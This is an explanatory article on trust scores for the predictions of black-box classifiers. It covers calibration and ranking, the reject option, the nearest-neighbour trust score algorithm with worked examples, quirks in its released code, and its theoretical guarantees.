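# Trust scores for the predictions of black-box models, and the problem of explaining the explainer

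## What does it mean to rely on a single prediction?

A trust score is a number that indicates how far someone can rely on one prediction of a trained machine-learning model. Jiang, Kim and colleagues proposed the best-known version in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018). It compares the model's output with the labels of similar past examples and needs no access to the model's inner workings. Trust scores belong to a wider family of tools for models that people cannot inspect. Some rate a prediction and others give reasons for it. Many of these tools are themselves hard to inspect, which raises the question of why anyone should trust them.

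Suppose a hospital's diagnostic model was right for 95% of past patients, and a doctor must decide whether to act on its prediction of "flu" for a new patient. The 95% is an average over all the past patients. The model could have been right for 99% of a group that makes up nine tenths of the cases and for only 59% of the remaining tenth, and her patient may belong to that tenth. *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models* makes this point about heart disease, noting that accuracy and similar measures average over many kinds of patient, so a clinician cannot easily use them to identify the patients for whom the model is likely to fail.

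The doctor could ask how accurate the model is on average, how reliable its output is for this patient, or why it produced that output. Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a tumour-grading model reached 74.03% accuracy, but its uncertainty measure separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

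An accurate model can also produce outputs for bad reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a model that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of messages held back from training. It relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The model had learned a quirk of the dataset, which its accuracy did not reveal.

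### The basic terms

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might take a patient's symptoms and test results and output "flu", "cold" or "pneumonia". A classifier is a black box if people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow its workings. This may be because a vendor keeps the code of a commercial product private, or because the model is too complex for anyone to understand, as a neural network with millions of weights can be even when the weights are public.

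Most classifiers also output a confidence score, the model's own number for how sure it is. A neural network usually computes one raw number per class, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The usual confidence score is the largest $p_j$. If the flu class has 0.92, the network's confidence in "flu" is 92%. A model is well calibrated when its confidence scores match how often it is right, so about 92 in 100 diagnoses made with a confidence of 0.92 should be correct.

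An explainer is a method that produces an account of why a trained model gave an output, such as a list of the symptoms that counted for and against "flu". Many explainers use a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. A short decision tree that reproduces most of the hospital model's diagnoses would be a surrogate for it.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup messages, fits its surrogate near a single input. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words, and runs the black box on each copy. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In a medical example from the same paper, sneezing and headache count towards "flu" and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

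SHAP instead divides the credit for an output among the input features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose the model gives "flu" a probability of 0.30 on average and 0.85 for this patient. SHAP might assign +0.35 to sneezing, +0.25 to headache and −0.05 to the absence of fatigue, which add up to the difference of 0.55.

An explanation of this kind does not by itself make a model trustworthy. In *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019) used Shapley values and an analysis of errors to explain a model of credit-card default. They judged the model probably untrustworthy because it relied far too heavily on the customer's latest repayment status. As an opposite case, they note that financial firms relied on neural networks to detect fraud for years before anyone had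 good methods for explaining them.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation or surrogate matches the behavior of the model it explains. If a surrogate tree gives the same diagnosis as the hospital model for 90 out of 100 patients, its fidelity is 90%, whether or not those diagnoses are right. Hall and colleagues warn that surrogates are usually approximate and low-fidelity.

In an audit, someone other than the model's builder checks whether the model behaves as claimed. For example, a regulator audits the hospital model by running it on her own set of patients and comparing the results with the vendor's figures.

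### Calibration and ranking

People often confuse two qualities of a good confidence score, calibration and ranking. Calibration depends on the scores' actual values, while ranking depends only on their order, that is, whether wrong predictions have lower scores than right ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect order.

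Suppose the hospital model diagnoses five patients and is wrong about one of them. The table shows three invented sets of confidence scores for the same five diagnoses.

| Patient | Diagnosis | Constant scores | Inflated scores | Reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| B | right | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| C | right | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| D | right | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
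| E | wrong | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Mean score (accuracy is 0.80) | | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| AUROC | | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The constant scores match the accuracy exactly but don't help a doctor find patient E. Although the inflated scores overstate the accuracy by 17 points, a doctor who rechecks the lowest-scoring patient catches the mistake. The reversed scores also match the accuracy on average, but the same doctor would recheck patient A and miss the wrong diagnosis.

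The reversed scores do fail a stricter test. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the formal definition of perfect calibration:

$$\Pr(\text{prediction is right} \mid \text{confidence} = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t$$

A score that met this condition could not rank predictions in reverse, since those with higher confidence would be right more often. It could still fail to rank them, as the constant scores do. In practice nobody has enough data to check every level $t$, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and measure the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by bin size. It can be zero even for scores that rank in reverse, as it is for the reversed scores when all five patients are in one bin.

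Jiang and colleagues write that even when scores are calibrated, a higher score need not mean a higher chance of being right. This is true if the scores are calibrated only on average or within wide bins, which is all anyone can verify on a real dataset, but it is false under the strict definition of calibration.

Real models show both kinds of mismatch. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) covers systems in which several AI agents deliberate over an answer. Across 23,391 candidate answers, mean stated confidence was 0.790 but accuracy was only 0.518. The AUROC was 0.721, so the confidence scores were too high but still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated on average while giving right and wrong predictions the same confidence, and reports that the confidence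 scores of right and wrong predictions overlap heavily on some datasets.

Improving a model's calibration usually doesn't change the order of its scores. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), found that the networks of its day were poorly calibrated, and that temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number, worked well as a correction on most datasets. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later reported that some newer families of networks were both highly accurate and well calibrated. But any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same patients at the bottom. Temperature scaling can reorder a few cases when there are many classes, but the gain is small. When Rabanser and Papernot tried it on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, calibration improved but the shortfall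 from a perfect ordering hardly changed. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the predictions, reduced the shortfall most.

### The reject option and the confidence baseline

Engineers dealt with doubtful individual cases long before neural networks were common. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and can reject a bad one. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for rejection and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

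Chow's rule follows from assigning a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, $c$ to a rejection and 0 to a right answer. If the most probable class has probability $p$, answering has an expected loss of $1 - p$, so the model should answer only when $1 - p < c$, or $p > 1 - c$. For a hospital that regards a wrong diagnosis as five times as bad as a referral to a specialist, $c$ is 0.2 and the model should answer only when $p$ is above 0.8. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

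Chow's rule assumes the true probabilities are known, but a trained model only estimates them. If its confidence scores are inflated, a threshold of 0.8 lets through too many errors. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommend choosing the threshold on a separate set of labelled cases, which needs no calibration. The threshold can be set, for instance, so that the model withholds 20% of its answers, or so that at most 5% of the remaining ones are wrong. Only the order of the scores then matters, although the error limit may not hold if new cases differ from the ones used to set it.

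Withholding an answer, or passing the case to a person, is now called abstention. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for it. A case may be ambiguous, as when a patient's symptoms fit flu and a cold equally well, or when the model is too simple to tell them apart. More training data of the same kind will not settle a truly ambiguous case. A case may also be novel, as when the patient has a disease absent from the training data.

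Abstention requires a score to act on, and the obvious candidate is the confidence score that the classifier already outputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested how well the highest class probability works for misclassification detection, which means ranking wrong predictions below right ones. One of their image classifiers had an error rate of 4.96%, close to that of the imaginary hospital model. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was 80%, which was misleading as a probability of being right. The AUROC was still 93%, because right answers usually had even higher confidence. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 86% on its wrong answers and 91% on images of random noise.

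This baseline is crude but has proved hard to beat. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with more elaborate methods under many kinds of change in the data and found that it performed best overall. Researchers who propose a trust score for finding errors therefore have to compare it with this baseline.

Even with a perfect ranking, a model's overall accuracy limits how accurate its selected answers can be. If a model is right on a share $a$ of all cases and answers only a share $c$ of them, the accuracy of its answers cannot exceed $a/c$, or 100% where $c$ is smaller than $a$. With a perfect ranking, the hospital could accept 95% of its model's diagnoses without an error. Rare diseases are a much harder setting. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), the language model Qwen-32B ranked its own answers on such diseases with an AUROC of 0.90, but it was right so rarely that at most 43% of its answers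 could be correct even if it answered only one case in ten.

### The intended uses of a trust score

Jiang and colleagues doubted that a classifier's own output is the best indicator of its errors, and built their trust score from labelled examples instead. They name four uses for the score.

One use of a score for a single prediction is to show it to users, such as a doctor weighing a diagnosis or someone choosing a film from a list of recommendations. The size of the number matters most in this use, and the trust score is at a disadvantage because it is a ratio of two distances with no fixed upper limit. A doctor who reads "3.2" beside a diagnosis cannot tell from it how likely the diagnosis is to be right.

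Another option is to override the classifier and send the decision to a human operator when the score is low. The 2018 method adds a score to an already trained classifier but does not set the threshold for rejection. The hospital has to choose the threshold itself, which means answering Chow's question of how bad an error is relative to a referral.

The score can also rank cases for human review, and it doesn't need to be calibrated for this. Suppose the model is wrong for 50 of 1,000 patients, and the doctors have time to recheck 50. Picking patients at random would catch 2.5 of the errors on average, while a perfect ranking would catch all of them.

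Finally, an operator can monitor trust scores over time to detect changes in the data. If a hospital replaces its scanner or a new strain of virus arrives, incoming patients may stop resembling the classifier's training examples. The operator can compute the scores without waiting for anyone to confirm the new diagnoses, so a general drop can prompt them to retest the classifier before the errors show up in patients' records.

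## How is the trust score computed?

Computing a trust score requires a set of labelled examples, a new input and the class that the model predicted for it, but not the model's confidence score. Jiang and colleagues use two algorithms. The first runs once, before any new input arrives, and removes the most isolated examples from each class. The second runs for every prediction and divides the input's distance to the nearest class that the model did not predict by its distance to the predicted class.

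Both algorithms treat an example as a point whose coordinates are numbers, such as a patient's temperature, age and blood counts. The distance between two points is normally the Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates.

### Removing isolated examples

The distance to a class is the distance to its closest example, so one odd example can change the score. If a clerk recorded a pneumonia patient as a flu case, every later pneumonia patient who resembled that one would seem close to the flu class. The first algorithm tries to remove such examples by dropping points with few neighbours of their own class.

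Take a class with a set $X$ of $n$ examples. For each example $x$, the algorithm finds the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour within the class:

$$r_k(x) = \inf\{r > 0 : |B(x,r) \cap X| \ge k\}$$

Here $B(x,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, the bars count the examples inside it, and $\inf$ gives the smallest radius that satisfies the condition. The count includes $x$ itself, so with $k = 10$ the ball has to contain nine other examples.

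The algorithm then finds a cutoff $\varepsilon$ and keeps the examples whose radius does not exceed it:

$$\varepsilon = \inf\{r > 0 : |\{x \in X : r_k(x) > r\}| \le \alpha n\}, \qquad \widehat{H}_\alpha = \{x \in X : r_k(x) \le \varepsilon\}$$

The number $\alpha$ is the fraction of the class to drop, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest radius that at most $\alpha n$ of the examples exceed. The remaining examples form the high-density set of the class.

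The hat on $\widehat{H}_\alpha$ marks it as an estimate. The ideal set behind it depends on $f$, the probability density of the class, which is high where examples of the class are common and low where they are rare:

$$H_\alpha(f) = \{x : f(x) \ge \lambda_\alpha\}, \qquad \lambda_\alpha = \inf\Big\{\lambda \ge 0 : \int \mathbf{1}[f(x) \le \lambda]\, f(x)\, dx \ge \alpha\Big\}$$

The integral is the fraction of the class that lies where the density is at most $\lambda$. The level $\lambda_\alpha$ is the value of $\lambda$ at which this fraction reaches $\alpha$, so $H_\alpha(f)$ is what remains after removing the fraction $\alpha$ of the class where the density is lowest.

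The density $f$ is unknown in practice, but a large distance $r_k(x)$ from $x$ to its $k$-th neighbour suggests that the density at $x$ is low. A standard estimate of that density is $k / (n\, v_D\, r_k(x)^D)$, where $D$ is the number of coordinates and $v_D$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $D$ dimensions. Only $r_k(x)$ differs between examples of the same class, so the examples with the largest radii have the lowest estimated density.

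Suppose that class A consists of (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and a stray point at (4,4), and that class B consists of (5,4), (5,5), (6,4) and (6,5). Let $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. Since each point counts as its own first neighbour, $r_2$ is the distance to the closest other point of the class. In class A, it is 1 for the four corners of the square and $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.243$ for the stray point. The stray point's estimated density is 18 times lower than that of the corners. The algorithm may drop $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ example from class A, so the cutoff radius is 1 and the stray point is removed. In class B, all four radii are 1 and the algorithm may drop only $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$ of an example, so it keeps the whole class.

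The filter is less effective against stray examples that lie together. If class A had a second stray point at (4, 4.2), each of the two would have a neighbour only 0.2 away, and the filter would keep both at the same settings. Removing them would require $k$ to be at least 3, so that the ball has to reach beyond the pair, and $\alpha$ to be at least one third, because they make up two of the six examples. However, a larger $\alpha$ also drops genuine but unusual examples from classes without errors.

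### Dividing the distances

Write $h(x)$ for the class that the model $h$ predicts for a new input $x$, and $d(x, S)$ for the distance from $x$ to the closest point of a set $S$. The second algorithm measures the distance from $x$ to the high-density set $\widehat{H}_\alpha(f_\ell)$ of every class $\ell$. Among the classes that the model did not predict, it picks the closest one, $\tilde{h}(x)$. The trust score, written $\xi$, is

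$$\xi(h,x) = \frac{d\big(x, \widehat{H}_\alpha(f_{\tilde{h}(x)})\big)}{d\big(x, \widehat{H}_\alpha(f_{h(x)})\big)}$$

Suppose the model predicts A for the input (4, 3.5). The closest example of B is (5,4), at a distance of $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.118$. Without the filter, the closest example of A is the stray point, 0.5 away, and the score is $1.118 / 0.5 \approx 2.24$, which is fairly high for a prediction that rests on a single odd example. With the filter, the closest example of A is (1,1), at a distance of $\sqrt{3^2 + 2.5^2} \approx 3.905$, and the score falls to $1.118 / 3.905 \approx 0.29$.

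The score of 0.29 is better if the stray point is a recording error, because filtering it out reveals a doubtful prediction. If the point is instead the only example so far of a genuine but rare form of A, the filter has discarded the one piece of evidence for the model's prediction. The algorithm cannot tell these cases apart because it uses only the distances.

### Reading the number

A score of 1 means the input is equally far from the predicted class and the nearest other class. A score of 2 means it is twice as close to the predicted class (*MACEst*, 2021). The minimum score is 0, and there is no maximum because the denominator, the distance to the predicted class, can be arbitrarily small.

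A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the class of the closest labelled example. A score below 1 means that such a classifier, using the filtered examples, would have chosen a different class from the model. In the example it would have chosen B. If the model had also predicted B, the score would have been $3.905 / 1.118 \approx 3.49$. The disagreement alone does not show which classifier is wrong, and on a hard task the nearest-neighbour classifier may well be the weaker one.

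The predicted class is the only information from the model that the score uses. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues tried a ratio of the distances to the closest and second-closest classes, ignoring the model's prediction. This ratio shows how clear-cut a case is, but not whether the model chose the more distant class.

A trust score is a ratio, not a probability, and its scale differs between datasets because its typical value depends on how far apart the classes are and how many coordinates the data has. A threshold that works in one hospital may therefore be wrong for another.

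A score near 1 can mean that a case is ambiguous or that it is unlike any of the examples. The point (3, 2.5) lies 2.5 from the nearest example of each filtered class, so its score is exactly 1 and the case is ambiguous. The point (100, 100) lies far from every example. If the model predicts B for it, the two distances are about 140.0 and 133.6 and the score is 1.05. The ratio does not show that both distances are very large, so an operator who wants to separate novel cases from ambiguous ones has to look at the distances too.

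The score can also be compared with the model's confidence. The software company Seldon includes the method in its open-source library, Alibi. Its worked example, *Trust Scores applied to MNIST*, uses a set of images of handwritten digits. It picks out the images for which the model's confidence is between 0.8 and 0.9 but the trust score is below 1, because the model may be overconfident about them.

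### Choosing k and α

Jiang and colleagues fixed $k$ at 10 in all their experiments and chose $\alpha$ by cross-validation, which means trying several values on held-back parts of the training data. The candidates were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They judged each value by how many errors were among the lowest-scoring predictions, using a fraction of the predictions equal to the model's error rate. For a model that is right 95% of the time, this means the lowest 5%. Choosing $\alpha$ this way requires the model's predictions for labelled cases, so it depends on the model even though the filter itself doesn't.

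For the larger image datasets they skipped the filter to save time, which leaves no settings to choose. On those datasets, picking an $\alpha$ by cross-validation did not improve the results. They also found the method was not very sensitive to either setting.

A stray example affects only the scores of inputs near it. If there are few such inputs, filtering will hardly change average performance over a test set. Without the filter, though, those few scores may be badly wrong, as in the example above, where filtering moved the score from 2.24 to 0.29. A doctor who relies on the score for one patient therefore has more reason to filter than the average suggests.

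### Choosing the coordinates

The formula doesn't specify which coordinates to use, and this choice can matter more than $k$ or $\alpha$. The simplest option is the raw input, such as a patient's measurements. Its main weakness is that the score then depends on the units.

Suppose a model predicts flu for a patient with a temperature of 39.5 °C and 8,000 white blood cells per microlitre. The closest flu case had 39.4 °C and 8,300 cells, and the closest cold case had 37.0 °C and 8,050 cells. The distances are about 300 to the flu case and 50 to the cold case, so the score is 50/300, or 0.17. If the hospital records the same counts in thousands, as 8.0, 8.3 and 8.05, the distances become 0.32 and 2.50 and the score is 7.9. The score was lower in the first calculation because the larger numbers made the blood count determine almost all of the distance.

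Seldon's *TrustScores*, the manual page for the method in Alibi, cautions that nearest-neighbour methods may be unsuitable when features differ greatly in scale. The usual remedy is to standardize each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, as Seldon's *Trust Scores applied to Iris* does with measurements of flowers. New inputs must be standardized with the means and standard deviations of the labelled examples. Standardizing gives every feature the same spread and so treats them all as equally important, even when some are irrelevant.

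Raw inputs work less well for images. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and distances to neighbours become less meaningful when there are many dimensions, an objection raised in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019). If the 784 pixel values were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the distance between two images would typically differ from the average by only about 2%, so most ratios of distances would be close to 1. Real pixels are far from independent, which makes the problem milder but does not remove it.

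The classifier itself can provide fewer and more useful coordinates. Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations, and images that the network treats alike tend to have similar lists. Jiang and colleagues tried the logits and the activations of the layer just before them, which has 128 numbers in their MNIST network and 512 in the others. In a third version, they reduced that layer to 20 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most.

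They are not quite consistent about how much the layer matters. When discussing related work, they write that more heavily processed layers generally work better, but when reporting the image experiments, they say they saw little difference between layers.

Later researchers have often used the next-to-last layer. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) did so for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) describes the trust score as a ratio of distances in that layer, as though the choice of layer were part of the definition.

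Using a layer of the network has two drawbacks. The operator needs access to the activations, which the vendor of a black box may not provide. The score also becomes a less independent check on the network. If the network has learned to treat a certain kind of pneumonia X-ray like a healthy one, the activations for the two may be close together, and a wrong prediction of "healthy" can receive a high score.

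An auto-encoder lets us compute trust scores without access to the classifier's internals. It is a separate network that learns to compress an input into a short list of numbers and rebuild the input from them. In its MNIST example, Seldon trains one that reduces each image to 64 numbers and computes the trust scores from those. But the auto-encoder is also a neural network, so the scores depend on a second model that is hard to inspect.

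### The released code

The paper's original code is in a Google repository, and Alibi's version borrows heavily from it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the repository as archived, with its last change in March 2023. Both versions differ from the published algorithms in ways that alter the scores.

Neither version filters anything by default. Both also measure the distance to the second-closest example of each class, but the published formula uses the closest. The table applies the two rules to the input (4, 3.5), again with A as the prediction.

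| Rule | Distance to A | Distance to B | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest example, no filter | 0.500 | 1.118 | 2.24 |
| Closest example, stray point removed | 3.905 | 1.118 | 0.29 |
| Second-closest example, no filter | 3.905 | 1.803 | 0.46 |
| Second-closest example, stray point removed | 4.610 | 1.803 | 0.39 |

Using the second-closest example prevents a single stray point from producing a high score by itself, which is part of what the filter does. It also prevents a zero denominator when the input is identical to a stored example. The code from Google (2018) adds $10^{-12}$ to the denominator as a further safeguard.

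Alibi lets the user choose the distance to a different neighbour or the average distance to the first several. It also returns the closest class that the model did not predict, which would give a doctor the alternative diagnosis. Alibi's distance filter does not count an example as its own neighbour, but Google's code does, so a setting of 10 means ten other examples in Alibi and nine in Google's code.

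Both libraries offer a second filter, which Jiang and colleagues mention but did not test. It checks each example's nearest neighbours across all classes and is meant to drop examples whose neighbours have other labels. In principle, this catches errors that the first filter misses. For example, ten pneumonia patients mislabelled as flu cases could be close enough to one another to pass a filter that checks only flu cases, but most of their neighbours might still be labelled "pneumonia".

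The code in both libraries does not achieve this aim. For each example, Google's version computes the share of neighbours in every class, pools all these shares and compares each one with a single cutoff. The filter keeps an example if any of its shares reaches the cutoff. With two classes, every example has a share of at least one half in one of them, and the cutoff cannot exceed one half unless $\alpha$ does. The filter therefore drops nothing at any $\alpha$ below one half. The code can also store an example more than once, so the second-closest example may be a copy of the closest. With three neighbours and $\alpha = 0.2$, this brings the score in the worked example back to 2.24.

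Seldon's *Source code for alibi.confidence.trustscore* corrects the pooling but filters by the largest class share among an example's neighbours, whichever class that is. Suppose an example labelled A sits in the middle of class B, and nine of its ten neighbours belong to B. Its largest share is 0.9, so the filter probably keeps it. An example on the border, with five neighbours from each class, has a largest share of 0.5 and is among the first the filter removes. The filter therefore tends to thin out the border between classes and leave the clearest labelling errors in place.

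### Computing cost and labelled data

Most of the computing time goes into searching for neighbours. MNIST, for example, has 60,000 training images in ten classes of about 6,000. If a program compared every pair of images within each class, the first algorithm would need about 180 million distances. The second would need another 60,000 for each new image, one for every training image.

Google's code and Alibi reduce this work by storing each class in a k-d tree, which sorts the points into nested boxes so that a search can skip boxes that are too far away. According to *Benchmarking Nearest Neighbor Searches in Python* (2013), the time to find the neighbours of all $N$ points grows with $N^2$ when comparing every pair and usually with $N \log N$ when using a tree, but the growth can be much worse when the data has many dimensions. This is another reason to reduce images to 20 or 64 numbers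 first.

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* describes the search as extremely demanding in computation and memory on large datasets. Faster software has made the computation less of a problem. For ImageNet, Kaur and colleagues skipped the filter and ran the search on graphics processors with FAISS, an open-source library from Meta. The operator still has to store the labelled examples, or their activations, for as long as the score is in use.

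Jiang and colleagues allow these examples to come from validation data as well as the vendor's training data, so a hospital could use its own past patients if it has confirmed their diagnoses. It needs examples of every class the model can predict, and the rule in the released code requires at least two of each.

Very unequal class sizes can distort the score. The fewer examples a class has, the farther away the closest one tends to be, even for an input that belongs to the class. Correct predictions of a rare disease may therefore receive low scores just because the hospital has seen few cases of it. If two classes cover the same area in two dimensions and one has a hundredth as many examples, its closest example will typically be about ten times as far away. In 20 dimensions, the factor is only about 1.26.

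## What does a high or low score guarantee?

A trust score above 1 means that an input is closer to the examples of the predicted class than to those of any other class. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a score far enough above 1 guarantees that the model has chosen the most probable class for the input, and a score far enough below 1 guarantees that it has not.

### Agreement with the best possible classifier

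The standard of comparison is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class given the input:

$$h^*(x) = \arg\max_{\ell}\ \Pr(y = \ell \mid x)$$

If 70% of patients with a given set of symptoms and test results have flu, 20% have a cold and 10% have pneumonia, the Bayes-optimal classifier predicts flu for all of them. No classifier that uses the same information has a lower error rate. Nobody can build a Bayes-optimal classifier for real patients, because that would require knowing the true probability of every diagnosis for every combination of symptoms and test results.

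The result about trust scores is Theorem 4 of the 2018 paper. Its main assumption is that an input closer to one class than to another by a set margin is more likely to belong to the closer class. Given that assumption and enough labelled examples, a score far enough below 1 implies that the model disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a score far enough above 1 implies that it agrees.

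In symbols, let $M_\ell$ be the true high-density region of class $\ell$, which the filtered examples only approximate, and let $\gamma$ be the margin. The assumption is that for every input $x$ and every pair of classes $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{d(x, M_i)}{d(x, M_j)} < 1 - \gamma \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr(y = i \mid x) > \Pr(y = j \mid x)$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$, if one class's region is less than 0.8 times as far away as another's, the first class must be the more probable of the two.

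Write $b$ for the true distance from $x$ to the region of the predicted class, $a$ for the true distance to the region of the nearest other class, and $\epsilon_n$ for the largest error in estimating any of the regions from $n$ examples. By the theorem, the model disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier if

$$\xi(h,x) < 1 - \gamma - \frac{\epsilon_n\,(a + b)}{b\,(b + \epsilon_n)}$$

and agrees with it if

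$$\frac{1}{\xi(h,x)} < 1 - \gamma - \frac{\epsilon_n\,(a + b)}{a\,(a + \epsilon_n)}$$

Both statements hold with high probability for all inputs and all classifiers at once. They cover every classifier because the distances to the classes do not depend on the classifier.

If the regions were known exactly, $\epsilon_n$ would be 0. With $\gamma = 0.2$, a score below 0.8 would then imply disagreement, a score above 1.25 would imply agreement, and a score in between would imply neither.

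The remaining terms allow for estimation error. Each measured distance can be off by up to $\epsilon_n$, so the score can be as low as $(a - \epsilon_n)/(b + \epsilon_n)$ when the true ratio is $a/b$. The theorem lowers the threshold by the difference between these two ratios. If the true distances are $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, an error of 0.1 lowers the threshold for disagreement from 0.8 to 0.73, and an error of 1 lowers it to 0.3. An error of 2.5 puts the threshold below zero, and since scores are never negative, the theorem then applies to none of them.

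The guarantee depends largely on the assumption, which already links distance to probability. The theorem adds that, with enough examples, the estimated distances are adequate. If the assumption is false, more data will not make the guarantee hold.

It can fail when a disease is rare. Suppose flu is 100 times as common as a rare disease, and a blood marker averages 0 in flu patients and 3 in patients with the rare disease, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the high-density region of each class holds its central 90%, the flu region ends at 1.645 and the rare-disease region starts at 1.355. A patient with a value of 2.5 is inside the rare-disease region and outside the flu region. That value is about 20 times as common among patients with the rare disease as among flu patients, but there are 100 times as many flu patients, so the patient is still about five times as likely to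 have flu. The Bayes-optimal answer is therefore "flu", but with plenty of data the trust score for "flu" would be close to 0.

The assumption can also be true of a dataset in one set of units and false in another. Recording a blood count in thousands, as in the earlier example of the flu patient, changes the distances but not the probability of any diagnosis.

### Agreement is not correctness

Even the Bayes-optimal classifier makes mistakes. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain set of symptoms have flu and 40% have a cold. The Bayes-optimal answer is "flu", and a model that gives the same answer is wrong for 40% of these patients. A model that answers "cold" disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier but is right for 40% of them.

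A very high trust score does not guarantee that the predicted class is very probable. The assumption requires the closer class to be more probable but sets no minimum margin, so a score of 10 is compatible with a probability of 0.6. A hospital that follows Chow's rule and accepts only predictions with a probability above 0.8 should refer such a patient to a specialist, whatever the trust score is. With more than two classes, the most probable class can have a probability well below one half, so a classifier can agree with the Bayes-optimal classifier on such inputs and still be wrong most of the time.

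Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem guarantees only that the score can predict when the classifier is making "an unreasonable decision", not that it can predict misclassification. In the example, "cold" would be unreasonable because "flu" was the better guess. A doctor who replaced "cold" with "flu" for all these patients would raise the share of right diagnoses from 40% to 60%, but she would also overturn the 40% that were right.

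### How much data the guarantee needs

Theorems 1 to 3 concern the size of $\epsilon_n$. They measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point in either set to the closest point in the other. If this distance is 0.1, every example that survives the filter lies within 0.1 of the true region, and every point of the true region lies within 0.1 of a surviving example. The measure is demanding because a single badly placed point can make it large.

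Theorem 1 covers data that fill all $D$ dimensions. For a class with $n$ examples, it bounds the error by

$$d_H\big(H_\alpha(f), \widehat{H}_\alpha(f)\big) \le C\left(n^{-1/(2D)} + \Big(\frac{\log n}{k}\Big)^{1/(2\beta)}\right)$$

The constant $C$ depends on the unknown density $f$. The first term comes from estimating the density level that cuts off the fraction $\alpha$, and the second from estimating the region given that level. At a distance $t$ from the edge of the region, the density differs from its value at the edge by roughly $t^\beta$. The theorem also assumes that the region never becomes arbitrarily thin.

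The first term shrinks very slowly when there are many dimensions. The table gives its value for a million examples, ignoring the constant, and the factor by which the number of examples must grow to halve it.

| Dimensions | First term at n = 1,000,000 | Growth in examples needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 16 times |
| 5 | 0.25 | about 1,000 times |
| 20 | 0.71 | about a trillion times |
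| 784 (raw MNIST images) | 0.99 | about 10^472 times |

These numbers show that in 20 dimensions a hospital could not reduce the bound much by collecting data from more patients. They are not the errors themselves, because $C$ is unknown.

Real data often vary in fewer ways than they have coordinates. Twenty measurements of a patient might depend almost entirely on age and the severity of the illness. The patients would then lie close to a two-dimensional surface inside the 20-dimensional space. Theorem 2 covers data that lie exactly on a manifold, a smooth surface of $d$ dimensions. The first term becomes $n^{-1/(2d)}$, so for a million patients on a two-dimensional surface it is about 0.03 rather than 0.71. The algorithm stays the same and doesn't need the surface or its dimension as input.

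Measurement error would push real patients slightly off any such surface. Theorem 3 allows a fraction $\eta$ of the examples to be noise scattered through all $D$ dimensions, and it still gives an error that depends on $d$. The proof relies on the noise being thinly spread. In a small ball of radius $r$ near the surface, the number of genuine examples scales as $r^d$ and the number of noise points as $r^D$. With $d = 2$ and $D = 20$, halving the radius divides the ratio of noise points to genuine ones by $2^{18}$, or about 262,000. The filter can therefore remove the noise based on its low density, as long as it drops more examples than there are noise points ($\alpha > \eta$). If 4% of the examples are noise and the filter drops 10%, it removes the noise and about 6% of the genuine examples.

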